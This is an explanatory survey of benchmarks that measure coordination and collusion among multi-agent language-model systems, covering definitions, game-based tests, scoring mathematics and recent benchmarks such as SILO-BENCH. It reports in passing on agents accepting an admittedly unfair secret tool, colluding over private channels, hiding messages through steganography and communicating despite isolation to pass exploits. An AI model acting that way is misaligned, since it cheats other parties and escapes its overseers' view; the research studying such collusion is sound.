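# Benchmarks for coordination and collusion among AI agents

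## What coordination, miscoordination and collusion mean

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test in which several AI agents work on one task and receive a score for the result. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure coordination, in which agents adjust their actions to one another's so that the joint result is good. They also use them to look for collusion, in which some of the agents cooperate against the goal or rules of the system they work in. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observed that developers test AI systems in isolation even though those systems will soon interact, and called groups of advanced agents relatively rare. That is changing, and the Asterisk magazine article *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes a shift of attention from single agents to teams.

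### Agents and the ways they communicate

An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads information about its environment, calls a tool (a search engine, a command line, a booking form), reads the result and chooses the next call. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives almost the same definition.

A system is multi-agent when two or more of these loops exchange messages or act on the same environment, and each keeps its own identity and its own record of what it has seen. The agents may all be copies of one model. A different line in each prompt, such as "you book for the heart surgeons", is enough to tell them apart. Their records then diverge, so one copy can have information that another lacks.

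Agents can message each other directly or write on a shared board, a running log that every member reads. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing collusion, lets agents talk on such boards for several rounds before any of them acts. Coding agents can also affect one another through a shared repository, a common store of program files that they all edit. Even if they never exchange messages, each change one agent saves alters what the others find when they next open the file. In Anthropic's research system, as the company described it in June 2025, information passes only between a lead agent and its subagents. The lead agent splits the question, writes a brief for each subagent and waits for the findings. It cannot steer the subagents while they work, and they cannot coordinate with one another.

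Some systems also have a private channel where some agents exchange messages that the others cannot read. Nakamura and colleagues add one to an otherwise cooperative task because the agents could use it either harmlessly or to collude.

### Three ways a group can fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the designer wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. All three can occur in a hospital with a single operating theatre. Suppose three agents fill the theatre's timetable, one each for the heart, bone and general surgeons.

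Suppose the hospital has told all three agents to get the most urgent patients treated this week, whichever department they belong to. Each agent opens the timetable at the same moment, finds Monday morning free and books a patient there. Three patients now hold one slot, and Monday afternoon stays empty. This is miscoordination, in which agents that share a goal reach a poor joint result because their actions do not fit together. Sharing a goal means that the agents rank all outcomes alike. Hammond and colleagues do not count two agents as sharing a goal if each wants the same prize for itself, because their objectives are only symmetrical. When the agents do share a goal, some timetable is best for all of them, and the failure can be measured by how far the actual timetable falls short of it.

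Individual skill does not prevent miscoordination. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can find a strategy that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, so an opponent's mistake can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the AI player plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8, assuming its partner will also choose well, and gets 1 when the partner does not.

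Even two competent partners can clash if they have learned different conventions. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 after it. Training can therefore make each agent better at following its own convention while making the pair much worse at coordinating. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and another model wrote the training examples, so the figures don't indicate how often present-day agents would collide.

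Miscoordination may plausibly fade as models improve. If agents want the same thing and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues accept much of this argument, but they expect miscoordination to persist where agents have no time to communicate, where communication takes too many resources or privacy forbids it, and where agents fail to notice that they need to coordinate. They see conflict and collusion differently, because more capable agents may pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

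Now suppose each of the three theatre agents answers to its own department and is scored only on that department's patients. Each exaggerates how urgent its cases are. The heart surgeons' agent also reserves Thursday afternoon, does not need it, and never releases it to the bone surgeons, who could have used it. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, where an alternative would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Here, another timetable would have done that for the departments. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Hammond and colleagues' example from language models is GovSim, a benchmark in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested there in 2024, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

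Collusion can occur under the hospital's common instruction if the heart and bone agents agree over a private channel to overstate the urgency of each other's patients. The resulting timetable has no double bookings or empty hours, but the general surgeons' patients wait. The two agents have coordinated very well, so a test that rewards only smooth teamwork would miss the problem.

Scholars do not agree on one definition of collusion. Hammond and colleagues place it mainly in settings where the designer wants competition, especially markets, and report that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors. Nakamura and colleagues instead consider a fully cooperative system in which a subset of agents, the coalition, steers the outcome away from the joint objective (the score the designer wants the whole group to maximise). The definition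 at the head of this section covers both. It does not require secrecy or intent, two marks of collusion among people. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to ascribe to a simple pricing program, and that the distinction between open agreement and silent understanding may not hold for machines that communicate in ways unlike ours. The definition does require a goal or rule fixed in advance, because two theatre agents that privately swap slots to avoid a clash exchange much the same messages as two that cheat the third, and an auditor needs that standard to judge which pair has colluded.

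### Independent and compound tasks

A task is compound if the value of one agent's contribution depends on what the others contribute, and independent if it does not. Addressing two hundred wedding invitations is independent, because three friends can split the pile and no one's work affects anyone else's envelopes. A dinner to which every guest brings a dish is compound, because if all three guests bring dessert, the dinner is bad however good each dessert is. Scheduling the operating theatre is also compound, because a slot one agent takes is no longer available to the others.

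Much of what people ask agent teams to do is closer to the envelopes. Anthropic gives the example of listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a share index of large American firms, where each company is a separate look-up. On the company's internal evaluation of research questions, a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes this mostly to the team using more computation. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many.

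Even an independent task has to be divided among the agents, and the division can go wrong. Anthropic describes a lead agent that told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic fixed this by giving each subagent more detailed instructions. Once the work is clearly divided, though, the agents can ignore one another, so a good score is almost no evidence of whether they could have adjusted to one another or whether two of them would have colluded. A test of coordination needs tasks with many dependencies between agents. Anthropic judged in 2025 that such tasks, which included most coding, did not yet suit multi-agent systems.

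### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A capability is what an agent can do when asked, while a propensity is what it does unasked. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour and gives the example of a system that assigns staff to jobs. The system may be able to find the most productive assignment but repeatedly produce a worse one because it favours workers of a certain age or gender.

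They also propose a way to measure the difference. Test theory usually models the chance of success on a task as

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the test taker, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ the sharpness of the step from failure to success. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

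$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only inside the band from $b_l$ to $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. If $b_u$ goes to infinity, too much of the tendency no longer makes success less likely, and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

A theatre agent's readiness to give way would fit this second curve, since all three agents would claim Monday morning if they had too little of it and leave the slot empty if they had too much. This is an extrapolation, because Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested other tendencies: preferring red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They shifted models from six families in both directions on each tendency. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour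 on tasks new to the models, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone.

A test of collusion can measure whether agents are able to collude or whether they would choose to. Ordering two agents to cheat a third shows how much damage they can do, but reveals little about whether they would have cheated without the order. To find that out, the experimenter has to give them the opportunity without telling them to take it. *PropensityBench*, a safety benchmark for single models, makes the same distinction between what a model can do and what it would do if dangerous means were available. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to groups. The experimenters offered agents from twelve models a secret tool that gave them a clearly unfair advantage in strategic games, and recorded separately which agents accepted and what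 happened in play afterwards. Some agents acknowledged that the tool was unfair and took it anyway. Acceptance also varied with the wording of the offer, so a collusion rate measured under one prompt is weak evidence about a model in general.

### From card games to language models

Before language models could act as agents, researchers tested coordination on game-playing programs that had learned by trial and reward. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses a card game in which two to five players build shared stacks for a joint score of at most 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and the group starts with only eight hints, so a good player must work out why a partner gave one hint rather than another. Programs that had trained together scored reasonably well with each other but badly with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues found the same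 weakness in Overcooked, a simplified video game in which two cooks make onion soup. In one kitchen layout, neither cook can serve a dish alone. The programs did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model of human play. Trials with real people showed the same pattern, less strongly. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests programs with others they never trained with, in more than 80 scenarios for two to sixteen players. The games range from pure common interest to pure competition. Programs that had learned to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than programs that had learned to maximise their own. Melting Pot did not include language. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) put a language model into Overcooked, where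 it could talk with a human cook through a chat window.

Tests of language-model agents then multiplied, but they covered the three failures unevenly. A survey written as a college class project, with references running into 2025, counted 32 papers with multi-agent evaluations. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, roughly half covered conflict, and 5 measured collusion; a paper could count in more than one category. All five collusion papers used party games. Two used Avalon and one used Werewolf, games in which players with secret roles try to mislead the rest. The other two used word-guessing games played in teams.

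The count comes from a Google Scholar search for "multi-agent", "LLM" and words such as "benchmark". OpenAI's o1 model screened the first 500 results and kept 85, and a manual review cut those to 29. Two more papers came from reference lists and one from colleagues. One person did all the collecting and sorting, often from the abstract alone. That person checked the model's screening on only 30 papers, all from the first three pages of results, so nobody knows how many relevant papers the model discarded further down. The search also misses research that uses neither "benchmark" nor "LLM". Hammond and colleagues had already described evidence of collusion outside games, in the petrol prices and in experiments on steganography, where language models hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

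The imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if many papers were missed. Reliance on party games also weakened the few collusion tests there were. The rules of Werewolf call for deception, so a win shows that an agent is capable of keeping a secret with an ally, but it is almost no evidence of the agent's propensity to do so where the rules forbid it. Researchers have since built collusion tests outside games, including those of Nakamura and colleagues, in which agents assign software tickets and arrange hospital patient transfers.

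## Checking whether a task needs coordination at all

A benchmark designer can tell an independent task from a compound one by writing down how the joint score depends on each agent's actions. Let $x_i$ stand for everything agent $i$ does and $F$ for the joint score. The task is independent if the score is a sum with one term per agent:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

Mathematicians call such a function additively separable. Agent 1 can affect only $f_1$, so its best action is the same whatever the others do. Write $x_i^*$ for each agent's best action. The team's shortfall is then

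$$F(x^*) - F(x) = \sum_i \left[f_i(x_i^*) - f_i(x_i)\right].$$

In a task that doesn't need coordination, agents lose points only when one of them does its own part badly. Agents that never communicate therefore score as well as agents that plan together, provided they do their parts equally well.

Miscoordination can lower the score only if $F$ contains a term with two agents' actions in it, such as $g(x_1, x_2)$. But a task with such a term tests coordination only if one agent's best action depends on what another agent does. For example, many benchmarks count a task as solved only if every part passes, which multiplies the results of the parts instead of adding them. If five agents each get their part right 90% of the time, independently of one another, the team passes only 59% of the time. Each agent's best action is still to get its own part right, whatever the others do, so the lower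 pass rate is not evidence of poor teamwork.

A score that is a sum can also mislead, because the agents may still need to coordinate. The operating theatre's score could be the number of urgent patients treated, yet the three surgical agents compete for a limited number of slots. The designer has to write that limit into $F$, for instance as a penalty for double bookings, which depends on several agents' actions at once. Agents may also need to coordinate because they have different information. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives planning and execution to different agents, includes only tasks whose written specification contains facts missing from the executing agent's files. Under its rule, a task that an agent can solve from those files alone does not require coordination.

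### Two agents and two modules

Suppose two agents have to inspect a program with two modules, A and B. Each agent has time to inspect only one module, which it does perfectly. Each picks its module by tossing a coin, without knowing the other's choice. The scoring rule determines how much their score falls if both pick the same module.

| Modules chosen | One point per inspection | One point per distinct module | One point only if both modules are covered |
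|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B and A | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B and B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose two agents each pick one of two modules at random to inspect. If the score is the total number of inspections, any choice is fine. If both modules must be covered, the agents fail half the time, even when neither makes a mistake in its own work. One message, "I'll take A", would raise their success rate from 50% to 100%. Without communication, the success rate falls quickly as the team grows, because $n$ agents choosing at random cover all $n$ modules with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 22% for three agents and 9% for four.

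Copies of one model may clash more often than if they chose by coin toss. If two copies each pick module A with probability $q$, they pick the same module with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which is 82% when $q$ is 0.9. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started on one software project at the same time. Eighteen created a branch, a separate working copy of the code, with the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code, even though the agents could have told one another their plans.

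### Scores that count distinct finds

Searches for bugs, facts or sources often use the rule in the table's middle column and count each distinct find once. If two agents find the sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, their joint score is

$$|S_1 \cup S_2| = |S_1| + |S_2| - |S_1 \cap S_2|.$$

The last term depends on both agents, so the task is not strictly independent. But that term only subtracts duplicates, so neither agent can invalidate the other's finds, and the pair never scores below its better member. The agents might misread each other's messages or make incompatible plans, but this would affect the score only if they both found the same things.

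The number of findings that agents duplicate depends on what share of the targets each one finds. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and two agents each find 30 of them at random. Their lists share 9 bugs on average, so the pair reports 51 distinct bugs instead of 60. If each agent finds only 3, the average overlap is 0.09 bugs, and the pair's score is almost exactly the sum of their individual scores. A search with far more targets than the agents can reach therefore needs little coordination, even if the agents spend much of their time talking.

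### Why independent tasks hide collusion

Suppose two agents inspect ten modules each, and each module has one flaw. The agents normally find eight flaws apiece but agree to report only five, so their joint score falls from 16 to 10. An auditor couldn't tell from this score whether the agents had colluded or had each missed three more flaws by accident. The individual scores wouldn't help, because they are 5 and 5 either way. Over many runs, the auditor might notice that the two agents do badly in the same runs, but difficult modules or a blind spot shared by copies of one model could also cause this.

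An additive score also limits the harm that agents can do by colluding. The most that a coalition $C$ can take away from the best joint score is

$$\sum_{i \in C} \left[\max f_i - \min f_i\right],$$

which is the total of what its members could take away by acting alone. Their agreement adds nothing to it. An experimenter who orders two agents to collude on such a task measures two acts of sabotage side by side, and learns little about what a coalition could do where its members' actions combine.

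Counting the distinct flaws that agents report makes it easier to tell whether a task needs coordination. When two agents find the same flaw, the score drops only if both keep quiet, because one report is enough to count it. Overlapping assignments waste effort when agents are honest, but they create a way to lower the score that requires both agents. An investigator still can't tell from the score alone whether the agents agreed to keep quiet, and would need their messages or a comparison with runs in which they had no chance to agree.

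### Thompson's scale of interdependence

Real tasks vary in how much the people or agents doing them depend on one another. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James D. Thompson distinguished pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence. Interdependence is pooled among bank branches, which each contribute to the bank's profit without relying on one another. It is sequential on an assembly line, where each station works on what the previous one hands over. It is reciprocal between a surgeon and an anaesthetist, who have to respond to each other throughout the operation.

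*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) summarises Thompson's view that pooled work needs only uniform rules, sequential work needs planning and scheduling, and reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, the most demanding form of coordination. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his claim that organisations that cannot contain the dependent work within a department use committees for sequential interdependence and task forces or project groups for reciprocal interdependence.

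*CoCoBench* (2026) makes similar distinctions for embodied agents, which plan actions in a physical or simulated space. The benchmark contains 897 instances of household tasks. Some only require agents to divide up independent subtasks. Others require them to act in the right order, avoid conflicts over an object that only one can use, or pass objects on through an intermediate buffer. Reporting results separately for each type matters because a team that divides chores well could have a good average despite trouble with shared objects.

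Ju turns Thompson's scale into a test of whether agents can produce a correct result without coordinating. The test rests on a theorem that computers in a distributed system can work without waiting for one another exactly when new information never forces them to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Pooled work meets this condition, and sequential work meets it if each output arrives in order. Reciprocal work meets it only when agents add to one another's output without overturning or restricting it.

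For practical use, Ju reduces the theory to five questions. Do the subtasks draw on a shared, limited pool? Does any rule require something to be absent? Can one agent's output make another's earlier output wrong? Does the correctness of one agent's output depend on the specific content of another's? A yes to any of these four counts as a need for coordination. If all four answers are no, the fifth question is whether the outputs always combine into a valid whole.

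Ju classified 65 business workflows on this basis and found that 39 needed no coordination, 9 only needed their steps done in the right order, and 17 needed more. All 17 involved dividing a limited resource such as a budget, staff or production capacity. Ju then ran ten of the tasks with agents built on three language models. In half the runs, another model, the orchestrator, assigned the work, passed results along and settled conflicts. Without the orchestrator, the pooled tasks still gave valid results 90 to 100% of the time, but the four tasks with a shared limit never did. In one of these four, five divisions had to keep their combined budget within $50 million. The orchestrator repaired most of the failures but multiplied token use by 2.3 to 4.4.

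The contrast is partly due to the experimental design. Agents without an orchestrator could not see what the others had requested. Ju set the models to temperature 0, which makes their answers nearly repeatable, so the ten repetitions of each task are not ten independent trials. The classification also depends on how an analyst divides the work. When Ju reclassified ten tasks under different but reasonable assumptions, three changed category. For example, allocating a common investment budget no longer requires coordination if each division receives a fixed share in advance. A benchmark designer who fixes the shares to keep the rules simple may remove the need for the coordination that the benchmark is meant to test.

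Ju's criterion concerns correctness, while the separability test also counts wasted effort. The difference matters for security work, which Ju classes as pooled. Four agents that audited four layers of a computer system produced valid reports in every run without coordination, but each already had its own layer. If they had been free to choose their layers, they could have duplicated one another's work, as in the example with two modules.

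A task's difficulty is a poor guide to its place on the scale. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks commonly used to evaluate multi-agent systems, GAIA (questions that require research and tools), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work). They looked for tasks with at least two substantial branches that needed each other's output, had to fit together at an interface or used a shared resource; a common input was not enough. They classed 49 of the GAIA tasks, 49 of the SWE-bench tasks and 37 of the Terminal-Bench tasks as essentially one line of work. Only 11 tasks had interdependent branches, all of them in Terminal-Bench. One language model proposed the labels and another changed 52 of the 150, so individual labels are uncertain. But the overall result for GAIA and SWE-bench would change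 only if the labels missed a great many dependencies, so a team's high score on either benchmark is weak evidence that its agents can coordinate.

### Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents could easily coordinate but had little need to. The company gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents could talk on a shared forum, and Anthropic asked them to review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each vulnerability the team submitted was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which many agents work in parallel without contact and each searches an assigned part of the code.

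With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. A swarm built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41.

The Mythos swarm made almost 13 times as many finds as the independent agents, but that overstates the gain from coordination. The swarm also used about four times as many tokens, so its advantage per token was about threefold, at roughly 100,000 tokens per find against 310,000. Anthropic had also confined the independent agents to the core directories of each project, while about half of the swarm's finds were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per find. Dividing all of the swarm's tokens by its core finds alone gives about 200,000 tokens per find, so a modest advantage may remain, but "roughly half" is too imprecise to establish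 it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reprints the chart with a caption that explains the restricted count, but also describes the chart as comparing single-agent and multi-agent setups. This could mislead readers, because both methods ran many agents. The methods differed in whether the agents could talk, where they could search and how long they ran.

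Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the independent agents found 21 vulnerabilities in total, so the swarm found more than half of them. The swarm missed the other 9, even though its 45 agents chose their own targets and the independent agents had fixed assignments.

The forum may well have helped. Agents in the swarm built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, and Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will come to dominate uncoordinated search. The experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed, because Anthropic also changed the search area and the length of the run. It shows even less about coordination failure because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that misses a bug does not directly undermine another agent's work. The main exception is peer review, where two agents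 could have approved each other's worthless reports and left the arbiter to catch them. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depended on one another, as in its next experiment, where swarms built a game.

### Practical checks

Writing down $F$ is easy for two modules but hard for a large software project. A designer can instead vary how the agents work together and check whether the score changes.

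The simplest check is to run the same agents with and without messages, keeping the search area and token limit the same. Anthropic could have isolated the forum's contribution this way. If the score doesn't change, the task may not need coordination, but the agents may also have ignored the messages or followed a convention, such as "agent 1 takes A", that made them unnecessary. The designer also has to block other ways to communicate. Agents can leave messages in shared files, and some have found ways to communicate even when developers meant to keep them apart. The Cooperative AI Foundation reviews one such incident, in which OpenAI's agents passed exploits to one another on a message board.

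Shuffling the partners tests the sum more directly. The designer takes two runs, swaps agent 2's work between them and scores the new combinations. For an additive score, the total cannot change:

$$F(x_1, x_2) + F(x_1', x_2') = F(x_1, x_2') + F(x_1', x_2).$$

Suppose two agents must inspect both modules. In one run agent 1 takes A and agent 2 takes B, and in another they do the reverse. Both runs succeed. If the designer swaps agent 2's work between the runs, one pair has inspected A twice and the other has inspected B twice, so both fail. If agent 1 had taken A in both runs, the swap would have changed nothing, even though the task needs coordination. The swap therefore reveals a need for coordination only when the partners' habits differ. The Overcooked programs described earlier, for instance, looked competent until they had to cook with people. Where the designer cannot combine finished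 work from different runs, as with two halves of a conversation, the agents have to repeat the task with new partners.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their grader could detect mismatches between parts of a solution. They took correct solutions to 12 tasks and altered one part of each so that it no longer matched another. In a housing task, for example, they changed an allocation but left the handover record as it was. The grader rejected all 12 altered solutions and accepted all 12 repaired ones. Scoring each part separately could have missed the mismatches. In one run, agents produced allocations and inspections for a market that were each consistent on their own, but 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations they depended on.

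The designer can also give one agent the whole task and all the information. If this solo baseline matches the team's score, the task does not need a team. If the single agent does worse, the work may be too long for one agent. That is a reason to use several agents, but it does not show that they must coordinate. If the single agent does better, dividing the work may have created the difficulty. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of coding agents succeeded 25% of the time, about 50% below a single agent that built both features. Calculating the coordination gap requires further baselines, because a team and a single agent may also differ in ability and computation.

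*TeamBench* also includes a lone agent that has the executor's tools but not the specification. If that agent solves a task, the task does not require the planner's information and does not belong in a test of coordination.

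## Tasks that split the information among agents

*TeamBench* withholds the written specification from one agent, while other benchmarks withhold some information from every agent. In these, the designer gives each agent one part of the data and asks a question that requires every part. Even a highly capable agent can't finish alone, so the result depends on what the agents send, whether the others use it, and whether anyone answers too early. A solo baseline is easy to add by giving one agent all the parts.

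### A sorting task, step by step

For *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 30 tasks of this kind, taking most of their ideas from programming exercises. One task is sorting. Suppose three agents must put the digits 1 to 9 in order. A program shuffles the digits and deals three to each agent, so that agent 0 holds 9, 2 and 7, agent 1 holds 1, 5 and 3, and agent 2 holds 8, 4 and 6. All three agents run on the same model. Each prompt includes a warning that no single agent has enough information to solve the task, and the prompts differ only in the agent's number and data. The agents have no leader unless they choose one.

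The agents work in up to 100 rounds. In each round they all read their messages and act at the same time, so a message sent in round 1 arrives in round 2. Depending on the version of the test, an agent writes to a recipient of its choice, broadcasts to everyone, or reads and writes files in a shared store. The agents have no tool for running code, so they do all sorting and arithmetic in text. When an agent thinks it has the answer, it submits the complete sorted list. It then takes no further part, and any agent still waiting for its data must continue without it. An agent that has submitted nothing by the last round counts as wrong.

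Two scores describe the result. The success rate is the share of the $N$ agents whose answer $\hat{y}_i$ exactly matches the true answer $y^*$, and the partial score averages a quality mark $q_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y^*], \qquad P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i.$$

For sorting, $q_i$ is the length of the longest correctly ordered subsequence in the agent's list, divided by the length of the full list. Suppose agent 0 submits the right list, agent 1 submits 1 2 3 4 7 6 5 8 9, and agent 2 submits nothing. The success rate is 33%. Agent 1's list contains seven digits in the right order (1 2 3 4 5 8 9, for example), so its $q_i$ is 7/9 and the partial score is 59%. Liu and colleagues call a run successful only if every agent is right, but they publish averages of $S$, which are higher than the percentage of runs that meet that definition.

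### Three levels of difficulty

The benchmark has ten tasks at each of three levels, which differ in how many messages an efficient team needs. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent works out a local result and one agent compares them. In the middle tasks, such as keeping a running total, each agent mainly needs what its neighbour passes on. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data. The levels roughly follow Thompson's scale from pooled to sequential to reciprocal interdependence. The number of messages needed grows in proportion to $N$ at the first two levels, and between $N \log N$ and $N^2$ at the hardest.

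Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models in teams of 2 to 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 62% success at the easiest level, 35% at the middle level and 12% at the hardest. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27% to 9% between the easiest and hardest levels, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B from 21% to 1%. Success also fell as teams grew, as the figures for DeepSeek-V3.1 show:

| Agents | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
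|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 62% | 36% |
| 5 | 72% | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 69% | 28% | 10% |
| 20 | 66% | 30% | 6% |
| 50 | 38% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 41% | 14% | 0% |

Each figure is an average over 30 runs, one for every combination of ten tasks and three ways of communicating, so the rise from 38% to 41% is too small to be meaningful. Team size also doesn't explain all the zeros, because DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on five of the ten hardest tasks, including matrix multiplication, at every team size, even with two agents. Larger teams also face a problem that would be harder for anyone, because each agent's share of the data stays the same and a hundred agents therefore have fifty times as much to sort as two.

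To control for the amount of data, Liu and colleagues also gave all of it to a single agent. At the hardest level, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded 80% of the time on the data for two agents and 10% of the time on the data for a hundred. The success rate for teams fell from 41% with two agents to zero with a hundred. The amount of data therefore explains much of the decline, but the single agent did better than the team at every difficulty level and team size. The comparison at ten agents is probably the most informative, with 60% for the single agent and 9% for the team. At a hundred agents, the single agent's success rate is so low that the team's could not be much lower.

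The exact size of the loss from working together is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents average 62% across the three levels in the comparison with a single agent, but 34% in the overall results. If the lower figure is right, the loss is larger than the comparison suggests.

### Gathering information and combining it

A team can fail because an agent never receives the data it needs or because it receives the data but uses it badly. Liu and colleagues try to distinguish these failures by subtracting the success rate from the partial score. At the easiest level, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial score of 88% and a success rate of 62%. They take the 26-point gap to mean that agents had gathered nearly all the information but could not combine it.

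The gap shows that many wrong answers were close, but not why they were wrong. At the easiest level, the partial score counts an agent as correct if its answer falls within a tolerance of the truth. An agent that has to average a hundred lists could come that close after reading only ninety of them, or after reading all of them and making an arithmetic mistake. The size of the gap is also doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.1's partial score averages 47% across the three ways of communicating but about 59% across the three levels, although both breakdowns should cover the same runs.

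Liu and colleagues examined the message logs from a sample of about 300 runs. Agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others in 37% of runs, disagreed about the answer in 30%, and miscalculated despite having all the data in 29%. A run could have more than one of these problems. One agent in a team of 100 submitted a checksum of 208 after receiving data from only 28 agents, when the correct value was 114. Another agent had all the data it needed but answered 619 instead of 620.

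The most common mistake was to stop gathering information too soon, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that agents communicate competently and fail mainly at combining what they learn. Knowing when one has enough information does require reasoning, but stopping early calls for a different remedy than combining information incorrectly. A rule against submitting before everyone has reported would prevent many early answers, while the agent whose answer was off by one needed a calculator.

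Agents also did better when they had time to plan. When they used direct messages, a round of discussion before they exchanged data raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success at the hardest level from 11.5% to 17.8%. Relying on one central agent seemed less helpful. In the hardest tasks, teams where one agent received over 1.5 times the average number of messages never succeeded, while 33% of teams without such a hub did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the data overwhelmed the central agent. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if hubs were more common in large teams, which fail more often anyway.

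### The means of communication

No means of communication was clearly best for both models, which suggests that delivering messages may not be the agents' main difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40% of the time with broadcasts, 39% with direct messages and 32% with shared files. GPT-OSS-120B did best with direct messages, at 20%, and worst with broadcasts, at 14%. The two models seem to cope differently with the demands of each method, since direct messages require an agent to decide whom to write to, while broadcasts require it to read everything.

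*When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on sorting. In its benchmark, MAS-BENCH, each agent sees one segment of the data, and together the agents must produce a single consistent order. They communicate by broadcast, by direct message or through a shared key-value store, where agents save entries under names that others can look up. Success dropped sharply as the number of agents grew. Agents lost track of the shared state, failed to finish consistently and followed different conventions. For example, if one agent sorts in ascending order and another in descending order, the joint list will be wrong even if each agent sorts its own segment correctly.

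Yang and colleagues then gave the agents a procedure in which they exchange general facts about the data early, share information with their partners' needs in mind, and check the result before committing it once. This substantially improved success with every model they tried, most of all with the shared store. Since the models did not change, at least part of the failure came from the lack of an agreed procedure. The results support those of Liu and colleagues but are not an independent replication, because five of the seven researchers worked on both benchmarks.

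*CypherMAS* (2026), a later test, removes nearly all the calculation. Each agent holds an encrypted text and the key to another agent's text. It has to send its text through a network to the agent with the right key and get the decrypted text back the same way. Every agent knows the network and who holds its key, so errors come from handling messages and tools, not from planning. The networks had 3 to 25 agents. In a star network, where any two agents are at most two steps apart, the success of capable models did not depend on the number of agents. In a chain, where messages have further to travel, the newer model GLM-5.2 made about twice as many calls as necessary under one message format because it sent duplicates, but it came close to the minimum when it could write free text. In a ring, small models used up their limit of 2,048 calls.

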